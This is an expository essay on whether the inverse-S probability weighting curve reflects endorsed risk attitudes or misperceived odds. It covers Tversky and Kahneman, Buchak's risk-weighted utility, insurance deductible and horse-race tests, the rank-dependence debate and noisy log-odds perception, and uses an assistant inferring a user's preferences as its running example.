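# Telling a considered attitude to risk from misperceived probability in people's choices

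## The inverse-S curve and why choices leave its source open

Economists and psychologists study attitudes to risk by having people choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. In these choices, most people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large probabilities smaller. A plot of the weight they give an outcome against its probability is therefore shaped like an inverted S. The source of this shape is harder to establish. A person may have thought about risk and want to choose this way, she may be wrong about the odds, or she may have read the odds correctly but have only a weak grasp of what they mean. The difference matters to anyone who acts on her behalf, including software that learns what its user wants from the user's choices.

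Suppose a person values a 5% chance of winning $100 at about $13 and a 95% chance at about $79. Each figure is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values as much as the gamble. The gambles pay $5 and $95 on average, so she values the first at more than twice its average payoff and the second at about $16 less than its average payoff.

Her prices follow from a formula that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted to choices between gambles and sure amounts. It is a probability weighting function, w(p), which turns a probability into the weight an outcome gets in a choice:

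w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. Their median estimate for gains was γ = 0.61. At p = 0.05, p^γ is about 0.161 and (1 − p)^γ about 0.969. The sum of the two, 1.130, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.222, so w(0.05) = 0.161/1.222, or about 0.13. At p = 0.95 the two terms change places and w(0.95) = 0.969/1.222, or about 0.79. If $100 is worth a hundred times as much to her as $1 (linear utility), her certainty equivalents for a 5% and a 95% chance of $100 are about $13 and $79. The curve lies above the diagonal up to a probability of about 0.34 and below it after that.

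Real people's choices come close to hers. Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory, each in three one-hour sessions at a computer. The screen showed a gamble, its expected value (the average payoff) and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven amounts narrowed down the point where the student switched. The median certainty equivalents for the two gambles were $14 and $78.

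Careless answers for trivial stakes are an unlikely explanation. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which Kachelmeier and Shehata paid students in Beijing about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. The students still priced a 5% chance, on average, at three times its expected value. (Those were selling prices, which tend to run higher than certainty equivalents taken from choices.)

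### Three readings of the same prices

Suppose an assistant has watched this person choose and now buys gambles for her. Her prices may express endorsed risk weighting, which she would stand by after understanding the odds and reflecting on the choice. If they do, the assistant should pay up to $13 for the long shot, because it is worth $13 to her.

They may instead come from belief error, if she thinks the 5% chance is really 13%. In that case, the assistant should tell her the right figure and meanwhile buy only at prices that make sense given that figure.

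Probability insensitivity is harder to correct. She has read "5%" and could repeat it, but she hardly registers the difference between 5% and 13% when she sets a price. Giving her the number again would not help. The assistant would have to put the odds in a form she can use, perhaps by showing her how a hundred plays of the gamble tend to turn out, and then find out what she wants. Belief error and probability insensitivity are both kinds of probability misperception, but the remedy for one does not work for the other.

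If she would pay $13 because she misperceives the probability, an assistant that copies her loses $8 of her money, on average, with every ticket it buys at that price. But if she endorses paying $13, an assistant that pays no more than $5 turns down tickets at $6 or $10 that she would have been glad to buy.

In the 1992 experiment, the students saw the odds and the expected value on the screen, so ignorance of the odds cannot explain their answers unless they disbelieved the computer. They also did not have to calculate the expected value themselves. But a student can read "expected value $5" and still have no good sense of how rare a 5% event is, so either insensitivity to probability or a considered taste for long shots could explain the answers. Tversky and Kahneman offered their theory as a description of choice, not a standard for it. But Woodford and his co-authors observe that economists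 often take prospect theory to specify people's preferences, and Rablen (2023) explicitly interprets the inverse-S curve as reflecting preferences, with loss aversion as a necessary condition for the curve.

### What the curve explains

The curve gained acceptance because it accounts for several patterns at once. The median student would pay $8 to escape a 5% chance of losing $100, which is more than the average loss, but only $84 to escape a 95% chance, which is less. Together with the prices for gains, this makes the fourfold pattern: people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this pattern. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998), traces it to how people weight probabilities on either side of the crossing point. Extra weight on small probabilities makes lottery tickets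 attractive and rare accidents frightening, while reduced weight on larger ones makes likely gains less attractive and likely losses less frightening. Because the crossing point is below one half, people also underweight a 50% chance, with w(0.5) at about 0.42.

Another is the common ratio effect. Someone offered $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000 may well take the sure money. If both probabilities are divided by four, so that she chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, she may switch to the larger prize. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, rules out this switch because dividing both probabilities by four cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. The 1992 curve predicts the switch. With linear utility, the 80% gamble is worth about $2,430, less than the sure $3,000. After the division,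 the gamble on $4,000 is worth about $1,040 and the one on $3,000 about $870. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, based much of their case against expected utility on reversals like this.

The way people value money could explain the bend for a single prize, even if they weight probabilities linearly, but it fails to explain their choices once the prize changes. A utility function that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again can reproduce every median for the $100 gambles. But that same function implies that an even chance of $50 is worth about $30, and the students' median was $21. Their certainty equivalents rose roughly in proportion to the prize, as they should if the bend comes from how people treat probabilities.

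With more than one prize, w needs more careful handling. Imagine a gamble with twenty equally likely prizes, all within a few cents of $100. If each 5% chance got a weight of 0.13, the weights would add up to 2.6 and the gamble would be worth some $260, far more than its best prize. Rank-dependent utility avoids this absurdity by applying w to the chance of doing at least so well. Order the outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of the gamble is then

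V = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ), where πᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ)

and πₙ is simply w(pₙ). An outcome's weight is thus w of the chance of getting it or something better, minus w of the chance of getting something strictly better. Tversky and Kahneman used this scheme for gains and a mirror image of it for losses, counting from the worst loss upwards, with a slightly straighter curve (0.69 in place of 0.61).

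Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. Under the 1992 curve for gains, the $4 gets a weight of w(¼), about 0.29. The $2 gets w(½) − w(¼), about 0.13, and the $1 gets the remaining 0.58. The $2 and the $4 are equally likely, but the $4 gets more than twice the weight because it is the best outcome. The worst outcome also gets more weight than its probability, and the middle one gets less. With linear utility, the gamble is worth $2.00, the same as its expected value, so a person can weight probabilities very unevenly and still price a gamble at its expected value.

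### Curvature and elevation

Richard Gonzalez and George Wu, in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (1999), separated two features that the single parameter of the 1992 formula ties together. They worked with a curve that has two parameters:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

This γ differs from the γ in the earlier formula. The curve raises the true odds, p/(1 − p), to the power γ and multiplies the result by δ to get the odds implied by the weight. γ controls curvature, or how strongly the weight responds when the probability changes, and δ controls elevation, or how high the whole curve sits. The person with the $13 and $79 prices has a γ of about 0.55 and a δ of about 0.76. Going from a 5% to a 95% chance multiplies the true odds by 361, but multiplies the odds implied by her weights by only about 25.

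Gonzalez and Wu called the curve's curvature discriminability and its elevation attractiveness, and many researchers understandably attribute the first to cognition and the second to attitude. As γ falls towards zero, the curve flattens everywhere except at its ends, until the person distinguishes only between "impossible", "possible" and "certain", which looks like a failure to take in information. Two people with the same γ but different δ respond equally well to changes in the odds, but one likes gambles more at every probability, which looks like a difference in taste.

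Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation of the bend suggests the same conclusion. They attributed it to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability matters less the further it is from both impossibility and certainty. On their curve, the step from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.19 to the weight, the step from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.05, and the step from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.29. Psychologists describe the perception of brightness and loudness in similar terms.

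The division is still a hypothesis and does not follow from the algebra. Someone who has thought the matter through and cares most about having some chance, and about being certain, will show a low γ without any cognitive weakness. Someone who suspects the experimenter of rigging the draw will show a low δ because of that belief, whatever her attitude to risk.

### Could a reasonable person endorse the curve?

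The best-developed case for endorsed risk weighting comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble is worth the utility of its worst outcome plus each successive gain in utility above it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Formally, this is rank-dependent utility with r in place of w, applied to the person's own probabilities. Buchak intends the theory as an account of rational choice. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she argues that a person pursuing her ends has to judge how much she values various outcomes and how likely each act is to bring them about, but that these judgments don't determine what she should do. She must also decide how far to trade a secure minimum against a chance of something much better, and two people who agree on every value and every probability can decide this differently without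 either making a mistake. Expected utility theory requires everyone to decide it the same way, with r(p) = p. For Buchak, the risk function measures how a person structures the pursuit of her aims, and is neither a belief nor a desire.

Buchak's usual example is a cautious person with the convex function r(p) = p², for whom a benefit loses weight faster than its probability falls. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) applies this function to a choice between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and the job 4, but with r(p) = p² the start-up's value drops to 3.10, so the cautious person takes the job. She would also pay only 25 cents for a 5% chance of $100, while the inverse-S buyer pays $13. It is unclear whether Buchak's reasons also cover this buyer, who gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcomes.

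Formally, Buchak's theory allows an inverse-S curve. It requires only that r never decrease and that it run from 0 to 1, and she explicitly allows people who stress the best case as well as people who stress the worst. The Allais paradox, the central example in her defence, also fits an inverse-S curve. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Buchak writes that these preferences require a convex r, but the inequality she derives requires only that r(0.11) − r(0.10) be smaller than 1 − r(0.99). On the 1992 curve the two sides are about 0.009 and 0.088, so people with Allais preferences could be either cautious throughout or inverse-S weighters.

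The usual reasons for an attitude to risk fit the inverse-S curve less easily. Wanting a secure floor supports caution, and wanting a shot at something big supports boldness. A buyer whose choices follow the inverse-S curve needs both reasons, each at a different end of the probability scale. She values the first 5% of probability at $13, the step from 45% to 50% at about $2.50, and the last 5% at $21. She could say that she places special value on having any chance at all and on having no worry at all, which is a coherent preference. But someone who could not tell middling probabilities apart would choose in exactly the same way.

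Losses make the defence harder still. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) discusses whether one risk function applies to all of a person's choices, and Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates suggest that for their students it would not. If r gives the better outcome of a coin flip less than half the weight, it must give the worse outcome more than half, whether the sums are gains or losses. By those estimates, all 25 students gave less than half the weight to the larger gain, but also less than half to the larger loss, which is the worse outcome. To endorse the whole fourfold pattern, a person would have to stand by treating outcomes differently according to whether they count as gains or losses, and a change of wording can often alter how they count. None of this shows that a given buyer of long shots is confused. Buchak's argument, if it succeeds, shows that a person may weight outcomes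 by rank. Whether this buyer would stand by her weights is a factual question about her, which some experimenters have investigated by showing people their own inconsistent choices.

### Why the choices alone cannot decide

Let s(p) be the probability as the person perceives it, and let r be the attitude she endorses, applied to whatever she perceives. A simple gamble offering one prize with probability p then gets the weight

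w(p) = r(s(p))

Her choices reveal only w, not the separate contributions of r and s. If she perceives odds perfectly, so that s(p) = p, all the curvature comes from her attitude to risk, and r is the inverse-S curve. If s is the inverse-S curve and r(q) = q, she is an ordinary expected-value maximiser who misperceives the odds. Both accounts predict the same choice for every gamble of this kind at every price. So do infinitely many others, since for any smoothly rising s that runs from 0 to 1, there is an r that gives the same w. In one of them, she is as cautious as Buchak's example but misperceives the odds so badly that her choices don't show her caution.

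| What lies behind her prices | How she perceives 5% and 95% | Attitude r(q) | Her prices now | Her prices if she perceived the odds correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude alone | 5% and 95% | the inverse-S curve | $13 and $79 | $13 and $79 |
| Misperception alone | 13% and 79% | q | $13 and $79 | $5 and $95 |
| Misperception and caution | 36% and 89% | q² | $13 and $79 | $0.25 and $90.25 |

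An assistant needs the prices in the last column, which range from 25 cents to $13 for the long shot. A price halfway between hers and the average payoff isn't safe either, because the cautious person's corrected price is lower than both.

A theorem of Buchak's shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fix her probabilities and her risk function uniquely, and her utilities up to the choice of scale. This doesn't settle the curve's source, because the uniqueness comes from assuming that her beliefs are coherent, with probabilities that add up to 1 over the possible events. Misperceived odds need not add up to 1. The person in the table's middle row perceives the 5% event as 13% likely and a 95% event as 79% likely, so if one of those events is the failure of the other, her figures add up to 92%. Anyone who applied the theorem to her choices would credit her with accurate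 beliefs of 5% and 95% and attribute the whole bend to r.

The method can still detect a coherent error in belief. If she thinks a horse has a 13% chance of winning when its true chance is 5%, she will be indifferent between betting on the horse and betting on 13 balls out of 100 in an urn, so the comparison reveals her belief whatever her attitude to risk. The method cannot detect probability insensitivity, because insensitivity distorts how she treats the chances in both bets.

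Gambles with several prizes help only a little. In the $1, $2 and $4 gamble, a person who misjudged each probability separately would misjudge the two ¼ chances by the same amount, so any difference between their weights would have to come from r. But if she misjudged the chance of getting at least a given amount, that could produce the difference without r. A researcher using such gambles must therefore first assume which kind of probability people misjudge.

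A general impossibility result about reward inference (using an algorithm to estimate what a person wants from what they do) shows that the difficulty extends beyond gambles. To separate r from s, a researcher needs something beyond the choices themselves. She can measure perceived probability directly, change how people learn the odds while assuming that their attitudes stay the same, or remove the risk and see whether the curve remains.

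## Insurance deductibles and racetrack bets

Homeowners choosing a deductible and racegoers placing a bet aren't shown the probabilities, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's students, who saw them on a screen. Economists estimate the probabilities from past claims or race results, and usually assume that the homeowners and racegoers have the same numbers in mind. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) explain why this assumption matters in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*. If an experimenter tells a subject that something has a 3% chance and the subject acts as if it were 7%, something other than a mistaken belief about the odds must explain the choice. If economists estimate from claims records that a homeowner has a 3% chance of a claim and she acts as if it were 7%, she may believe that it is 7%. She may also be right, if she knows something about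 her pipes that the records don't show.

Errors in belief can therefore affect estimates from field data, whereas stating the odds largely rules them out. In their survey of field estimates, *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018) write the estimated curve as a composite of two functions, r(s(p)) in the notation used earlier, where s turns the true probability into a belief and r turns that belief into a weight. They add that if the curve bends mostly because people misperceive the odds, economists have to decide whether to judge a policy by people's mistaken beliefs or by the actual odds.

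A person's choices among several levels of insurance cover can show how much of her caution comes from the way she values money and how much comes from the weight she puts on a loss. If she only overweights the chance of a loss, full cover is worth exactly twice as much to her as cover for half the loss. If each dollar also matters more to her the poorer she gets, the first half of the cover is worth more than the second, so full cover is worth less than double. However, these choices can't show why she gives the loss the weight she does.

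### Two losses and two deductibles

A deductible is the part of a claim that the policyholder pays herself. Suppose she has wealth W and one policy with premium P and deductible D. Her policy is then worth

ω u(W − P − D) + (1 − ω) u(W − P)

where ω is the weight on having a claim. If she has a false belief, ω is the probability she believes in. If she knows the odds and weights them, ω is w(p). A claim leaves her worse off than no claim under every policy on offer, so the ranking of the outcomes never changes and the two accounts predict the same choices.

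In 2013, Barseghyan and his co-authors proposed studying people who insure against two losses, such as damage to a house and damage to a car, and choose a deductible for each. A person's deductibles determine which claim would cost her more. Her belief about the chance of a car accident shouldn't depend on the deductible she picked, so under belief error the weight on each loss stays the same when the ranking of the two losses by cost changes, whereas under rank-dependent utility the weights change with the ranking.

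For an example they use a curve based on their earlier estimates from home and car insurance:

π(m) = 0.061 + 1.186m − 2.634m²

The probability of a loss is m, and the curve is meant only for small m. Suppose each loss has a 9% chance and the two never happen in the same year. The curve gives π(0.09) ≈ 0.146 and π(0.18) ≈ 0.189. A person with a false belief about the probabilities gives each loss a weight of 0.146, whatever her deductibles. A rank-dependent weighter gives 0.146 to the loss with the larger deductible, but only 0.189 − 0.146, or about 0.043, to the other. She therefore gives the first loss more than three times the weight of the second, though both are equally likely.

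This draws her towards equal deductibles. Suppose she has linear utility, her home deductible is $500, and the car insurer takes $10 off the premium for every extra $100 of deductible. While the car deductible is below $500, a car claim is the smaller loss, and by her weights another $100 of deductible costs her only about $4.30, so she takes the discount. Above $500, the car claim becomes the larger loss and the next $100 costs her about $14.60, so she stops at $500. With a $250 home deductible, she would stop at $250. For the person with a false belief, every extra $100 costs about $14.60, so she turns down the discount from the start and keeps the lowest car deductible on offer, whatever her home deductible.

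Barseghyan and colleagues checked this on simulated data. They created 5,000 policyholders who had the same preferences but different premiums and chances of a loss (9.1% on average). Each chose two deductibles from $100, $250, $500 and $1,000, and random noise changed about a fifth of the choices. In one run the curve was a false belief and in the other it was rank-dependent weighting, with risk aversion set so that the average policyholder was about equally cautious in both. The correlation between the two deductibles was 0.05 under belief error and 0.70 under rank-dependent weighting. The researchers then fitted a belief-error model to the rank-dependent choices, allowing the belief curve, risk aversion and amount of noise to change. The best fit produced a correlation of only 0.03.

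Real households' choices would be harder to interpret. Nervous households tend to take low deductibles on everything, so differences in caution between households could make deductibles correlate across policies even if every household weighted losses by false beliefs. Some people will also choose $500 twice because one number is easier to remember. A researcher would need to find more households with exactly equal deductibles than these habits and similar premiums and risks can explain.

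A low correlation would be ambiguous too, because the test assumes that people consider both policies together. A household that considers its car insurance in March and its home insurance in September faces two separate choices with one possible loss each. In that case, a rank-dependent weighter behaves just like someone with a false belief about the probability of a loss.

Nobody appears to have run the test on actual policies. The 2018 survey repeats the argument and cites the 2013 paper. In 2015 the same four economists came closer with a study of choices across a range of insurance products, which addressed a condition the test needs. It showed that the implications of probability weighting depend on whether people consider home and car insurance together, because this changes how the outcomes rank.

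### Win bets and exotic bets

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, ran a related test on real bets, using records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. A person who backed the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of her stakes, one who bet at random lost 23%, and one who backed only horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. Bettors set the odds at American tracks, because the track pools their stakes, takes a cut and divides the rest among the winners. They evidently put too much money on outsiders and too little on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias.

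Bets on a horse to win can't show whether people back longshots because they love risk or because they misperceive probabilities. Suppose a 100/1 horse wins once in 259 races, which matches the 61% average loss. A bettor who knows this might still bet because she loves risk, and values being $100 up rather than $1 down 259 times as much as she values keeping her dollar. Another bettor might care only about average winnings but act as if the horse won once in 101 races. At any other odds, we can likewise choose a utility or a perceived probability that explains the bets, so both accounts fit the record of win bets perfectly. Earlier attempts to separate them with win bets alone disagreed, with Jullien and Salanié (2000) favouring misperception and Gandhi (2007) favouring risk preference.

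Snowberg and Wolfers turned to exotic bets. An exacta names the first two horses in order, a quinella names the first two in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. A risk lover with accurate beliefs cares only about the overall chance of winning and the payout, so she will accept the same poor return on a 39/1 exacta as on a 39/1 horse. In the misperception account, the bettor first judges how likely one horse is to win, then how likely the other is to come second if it does. Both chances may be moderate even when the exacta is a long shot, and bettors misjudge moderate chances much less than small ones.

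Leaving the track's cut aside, a bettor who believes odds of 4/1 on horse A and 9/1 on horse B gives A a 20% chance of winning and B a 10% chance. If A wins, B's chance of second place is its share of the remaining 80%, which is 10/80, or 12.5%. The exacta with A first then has a chance of 0.2 × 0.125 = 2.5%, or odds of 39/1. With B first, the chance is 0.1 × 20/90, or about 2.2%, which gives odds of 44/1. The quinella's chance is the sum of the two, which gives odds of about 20/1. Bettors actually set average odds of 39/1, 44/1 and 20/1 for such pairs.

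Across all the exotic bets, the misperception model predicted prices better than the risk-love model, though by much more for trifectas than for quinellas:

| Bet | Average error, risk-love model | Average error, misperception model | Bets where the misperception model came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta (197,551 bets) | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella (70,169 bets) | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
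| Trifecta (137,756 bets) | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

These errors are large for both models, and at long odds Snowberg and Wolfers found patterns that neither explains well. The comparison also assumes that the remaining horses keep the same relative chances in the race for second place. This assumption can fail, for instance when a favourite loses because it was injured. Snowberg and Wolfers repeated the comparison with second-place chances estimated directly from results, and the misperception model still came closer more often for all three types of bet, though for quinellas only 51.3% of the time.

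Their last test avoids that assumption. Given that A and B took the first two places, each model uses the payouts to estimate which of them won. The risk-love model divides the utility of the quinella's payout by the utility of the winning exacta's payout. If utility were proportional to the payout, that ratio would be 21/40 with A first, just over one half. But a risk lover's utility rises faster than the payout, so the model puts A's chance below one half even though A is the favourite. When B wins, the track records only the payout on the exacta with B first, and the same calculation puts B's chance below one half, so whichever horse wins, the model's estimate favours the other. Over 60,288 races, a regression of the actual result on each model's estimate gave a coefficient of 0.63 for the misperception model and −0.59 for the risk-love model.

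This is strong evidence against the view that bettors judge every probability accurately and simply love risk. It is weaker evidence that they hold false beliefs, because the "misperception" class also includes bettors who know the true odds but weight them as prospect theory describes. Snowberg and Wolfers write in a footnote that the class's weighting function can equally express a preference over types of gambles, and they admit in their conclusion that neither label is very accurate. Later authors have sometimes overlooked this. For example, *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) cites their paper as support for biased beliefs, and in the same sentence describes those beliefs as overweighting in the manner of prospect theory.

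The "risk-love" class is also wider than its name suggests. Snowberg and Wolfers show that a bettor who weights the overall chance of the exacta, instead of the chance of each step, would set the same prices as a risk lover. Buchak's risk function also works on overall chances, so the exotic bets count against endorsed risk weighting in her form as well as against risk love. These bets fit a bettor with false beliefs well, because someone who thinks that A has a 20% chance of winning and B then has a 12.5% chance of finishing second ought to multiply the two.

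These prices don't prove that bettors are misinformed, however. In laboratory experiments, people often evaluate compound gambles one stage at a time, and a bettor who weights each stage separately would set these prices even if she knew the odds perfectly. Snowberg and Wolfers suggest that debiasing a bettor could make her gambling much cheaper. It could if she has the odds wrong, but a bettor who knows them and likes long shots anyway has no mistake to correct.

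### Do the weights depend on rank?

The deductible test treats rank dependence as a sign that a choice reflects a preference rather than a false belief. If people weight probabilities unevenly but ignore how the outcomes rank, a person who knows the odds will choose deductibles just as someone with a false belief does, and the test will wrongly attribute a false belief to her. In *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2014) set out to measure whether rank matters.

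The experimenters used gambles with three prizes. In one, a person has a 40% chance of a prize X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. They add $5 to the $24 prize and find the amount, k, that they can take off the $18 prize before she stops preferring the change. This amount depends on the weight of the $24 prize relative to that of the $18 prize. Expected utility theory predicts that k is the same whatever X is, while rank-dependent utility predicts that k changes when X crosses $24. On the 1992 curve with linear utility, the $24 prize has a weight of about 0.16 when X is above it and about 0.32 when X lies between the other two prizes. The $18 prize keeps a weight of 0.47, so k should rise from about $1.76 to $3.41 when X falls below $24.

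The subjects' average k was $4.34 with X above $24 and $4.32 with X in between. Across all the probabilities Bernheim and Sprenger tried, the measured weights changed by −3% to +3%. Curves fitted to the same people's choices between simple gambles and sure amounts had the usual inverse-S shape and implied changes of 20% to 40%. People seemed to weight probabilities unevenly without regard to rank. They also valued a gamble less when the experimenters split one prize into two slightly different ones. The experimenters suggested that people avoid gambles with more outcomes because these are harder to understand. The study appeared in *Econometrica* in 2020 as *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*.

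Defenders of rank dependence replied within weeks. In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (2020), Abdellaoui, Li, Wakker and Wu argue that the experiment captured rules of thumb instead of preferences. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) develops this argument. Subjects made hundreds of choices between nearly identical gambles that differed by a few dollars, which they had only some chance of being paid. The prize X was also the same in both options, which encouraged subjects to ignore it. A subject who ignores X will appear to ignore rank, whatever her real weights are. Wakker points out that Weber and Kirsner prevented this in 1997 and found rank dependence. Wakker, Diecidue and Zeelenberg mostly found it too in 2007, using differences of at least €20, though some of their results contradicted the theory in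 other ways.

He also argues that rank-independent weights are no substitute, because they can make a gamble with many nearly equal prizes come out worth several times its best prize, an absurdity that rank-dependent utility avoids.

In *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) reran the experiment with 697 people in seven versions. They drew the probabilities as pictures, had people practise drawing from the gamble, cut the number of choices in most versions, and added tasks in which the two options shared no prize. They also moved X below $18. The average change in k was 3% or less each time X crossed another prize. They answer the complaint about tired or bored subjects by arguing that tiredness should have dulled every effect, yet the subjects in the original study responded strongly and unevenly to changes in probability.

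Wakker objects that this study mostly raised the prizes and not the differences between them, which give people a reason to think. Only one version with real payments raised the difference, to $20, and he sees possible rank dependence in its results. The log change in k was −0.15, with a standard error of 0.07. But the inverse-S curve predicts a change in the opposite direction, so if this is rank dependence, it looks more like Buchak's cautious person than the buyer of long shots. A version with hypothetical payments and a difference of $80 showed almost no change. In an online appendix (2022), Wakker adds that many earlier studies had already found weak or reversed rank dependence between middle and best prizes, and that the effect is stronger between middle and worst. Bernheim and Sprenger published a longer reply in 2023, which Wakker (2024) disputes.

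The follow-up makes it unlikely that crossed-out prizes explain the whole result, and it is hard to reconcile with rank effects as large as the 1992 curve implies. But rank could still matter, especially when more money is at stake. The question for deductibles is how people treat an unlikely loss when it goes from being the worst outcome to the second worst. These experiments offered gains, most with chances of 30% or more, so they give only indirect evidence about two unlikely insurance claims.

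If Bernheim and Sprenger are right, the deductible test is weaker, and so is the case that people endorse their risk weighting. Buchak defends only weights that depend on rank. Someone whose weights ignore rank could pay more for a gamble than its best prize is worth, and few people would stand by that choice once it was explained to them.

### When a rank-dependent weight is a mistake

If Wakker is right, the deductible test may detect rank dependence, but rank dependence can come from an error. For example, a policyholder who cares only about her average costs might have deductibles of $500 and $250, with a 9% chance of each claim. She estimates how likely she is to pay at least $500 this year and how likely she is to pay at least $250, rather than how likely each accident is. The correct answers are 9% and 18%, but she guesses 14.6% and 18.9%.

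Her guesses give the larger loss a weight of 0.146 and the smaller one 0.043, the same weights as in the rank-dependent example. She will be drawn to equal deductibles for the same reason, and the test will count her wrong guesses as a preference. This error is possible because Barseghyan and colleagues assume that people misjudge the probability of each event separately.

Attention can have the same effect on a policyholder who knows both probabilities, if she dwells on the larger bill and hardly thinks about the smaller one. She might defend this as a sensible concern with the worst case, or she might be embarrassed to learn that she wants $14.60 to accept a risk on her car that she would have accepted for $4.30 if her home deductible had been higher. Asking people what they think the odds are would expose the first policyholder's wrong guesses, but would not reveal whether the second policyholder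 endorses her choice.

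## Judging frequencies: imprecise perception as a source of the curve

We can infer what homeowners and racegoers think of the odds only from choices with money at stake. In a laboratory, psychologists can remove the money by showing people several hundred black and white dots, too many to count, and asking what percentage are black. Answering doesn't involve an attitude to risk, yet most people overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones, just as people who bet on long shots seem to do when they decide how much a bet is worth.

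In *Ubiquitous log odds* (2012), Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney gathered 20 datasets from 12 studies of gambles, frequency judgments and confidence, including people's guesses at how often each letter occurs in written English. Gonzalez and Wu's two-parameter curve fitted them well. The curve becomes a straight line with slope γ on a scale of log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which puts 50% at 0, 5% at about −2.94 and 95% at about 2.94. Zhang, Ren and Maloney point out in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (2020) that the formula summarises the data but does not explain them.

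### How noise bends the curve

Suppose a person's mind registers a probability as a point on the log-odds scale, with some random error. On this scale, 2% and 12% lie about equally far from 5%, so either could produce a reading of 5%. If she has met chances like 12% much more often than chances like 2%, the reading is probably too low. She will make smaller errors on average if she moves each reading some way towards the value she expected beforehand, which statisticians call her prior.

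If the errors and the prior both follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, her best estimate is

L(estimate) = k·m + (1 − k)·L(p₀), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here L stands for log odds, m is the noisy reading, p₀ is the centre of her prior, σ is the spread of the errors and τ is the spread of the prior. Without noise, k equals 1 and she takes every reading at face value. The more noise there is, the smaller k becomes and the more she relies on her prior.

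If k = 0.6 and her prior is centred on 40%, the prior's log odds are about −0.41. When the true chance is 5%, her reading averages −2.94, so her typical estimate is 0.6 × (−2.94) + 0.4 × (−0.41) = −1.93, or about 12.7%. When the true chance is 95%, the same calculation gives 1.60, or about 83%. If she cares only about average payoffs, she would therefore offer about $12.70 for a 5% chance of $100 and $83 for a 95% chance, with no taste for long shots and no fear of losing a near-certain prize. The 1992 weighting function gave 13% and 79%, and with k = 0.55 and a prior of 35%, she would offer almost exactly $13 and $79. The curve crosses the diagonal at her prior, so even its elevation, which looks like a matter of taste, could come from the odds she expects.

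To explain why the mind might use log odds, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, start from how people perceive numbers. People can tell 20 dots from 10 more easily than 110 from 100, as if the mind registered quantities by their logarithms. Someone judging what share of dots are black could register the numbers of black and white dots in this way and take the difference between the two logarithms, which is the log odds.

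She doesn't even have to expect middling odds for the curve to bend. A prior that treats every percentage as equally likely becomes a peaked one on the log-odds scale, because the half of all percentages between 25% and 75% takes up only 2.2 units, while those between 1% and 25% take up 3.5. For this flat prior, the formula of Tong and colleagues implies that her average estimate exceeds the true probability by about

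2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

which is positive below 50% and negative above it. With σ = 0.5, she takes 5% for about 7% and 95% for about 93%. That is a much gentler bend than the one in most people's prices, so a flat prior would need a good deal more noise to account for them.

### The same people with dots and gambles

Zhang, Ren and Maloney tested whether the two kinds of distortion go together by giving 75 people both tasks. Each person priced 165 gambles in much the same way as Tversky and Kahneman's students. The gambles combined 15 pairs of prizes with 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%. In the other task, each person saw 330 displays of 200 to 600 dots and clicked on a scale to report the percentage of dots in one colour. The true percentages were the same as the 11 probabilities in the gambles. Fifty-one of the participants repeated both tasks on another day.

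Most people showed the inverse-S curve in both tasks, and about a tenth showed the opposite shape. The distortions were small for dots. In earlier studies, the curve for dots usually crossed the diagonal near 50%, while the curve for gambles crossed it at about 37%.

Each person's two curves had little in common. The slopes showed no positive correlation across the tasks, so people with a strongly bent curve for gambles did not tend to have one for dots. The crossing points correlated at 0.23. The strongest correlation Zhang and colleagues found, 0.40, was for what they call Thurstone capacity, the length of a person's internal scale relative to the noise on it. This measure correlated from one day to the next at 0.60 for gambles and 0.56 for dots, so 0.40 across such different tasks is fairly high. But the researchers estimated the noise from how erratic a person's answers were, so the correlation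 could partly reflect rushing, which makes answers erratic in both tasks.

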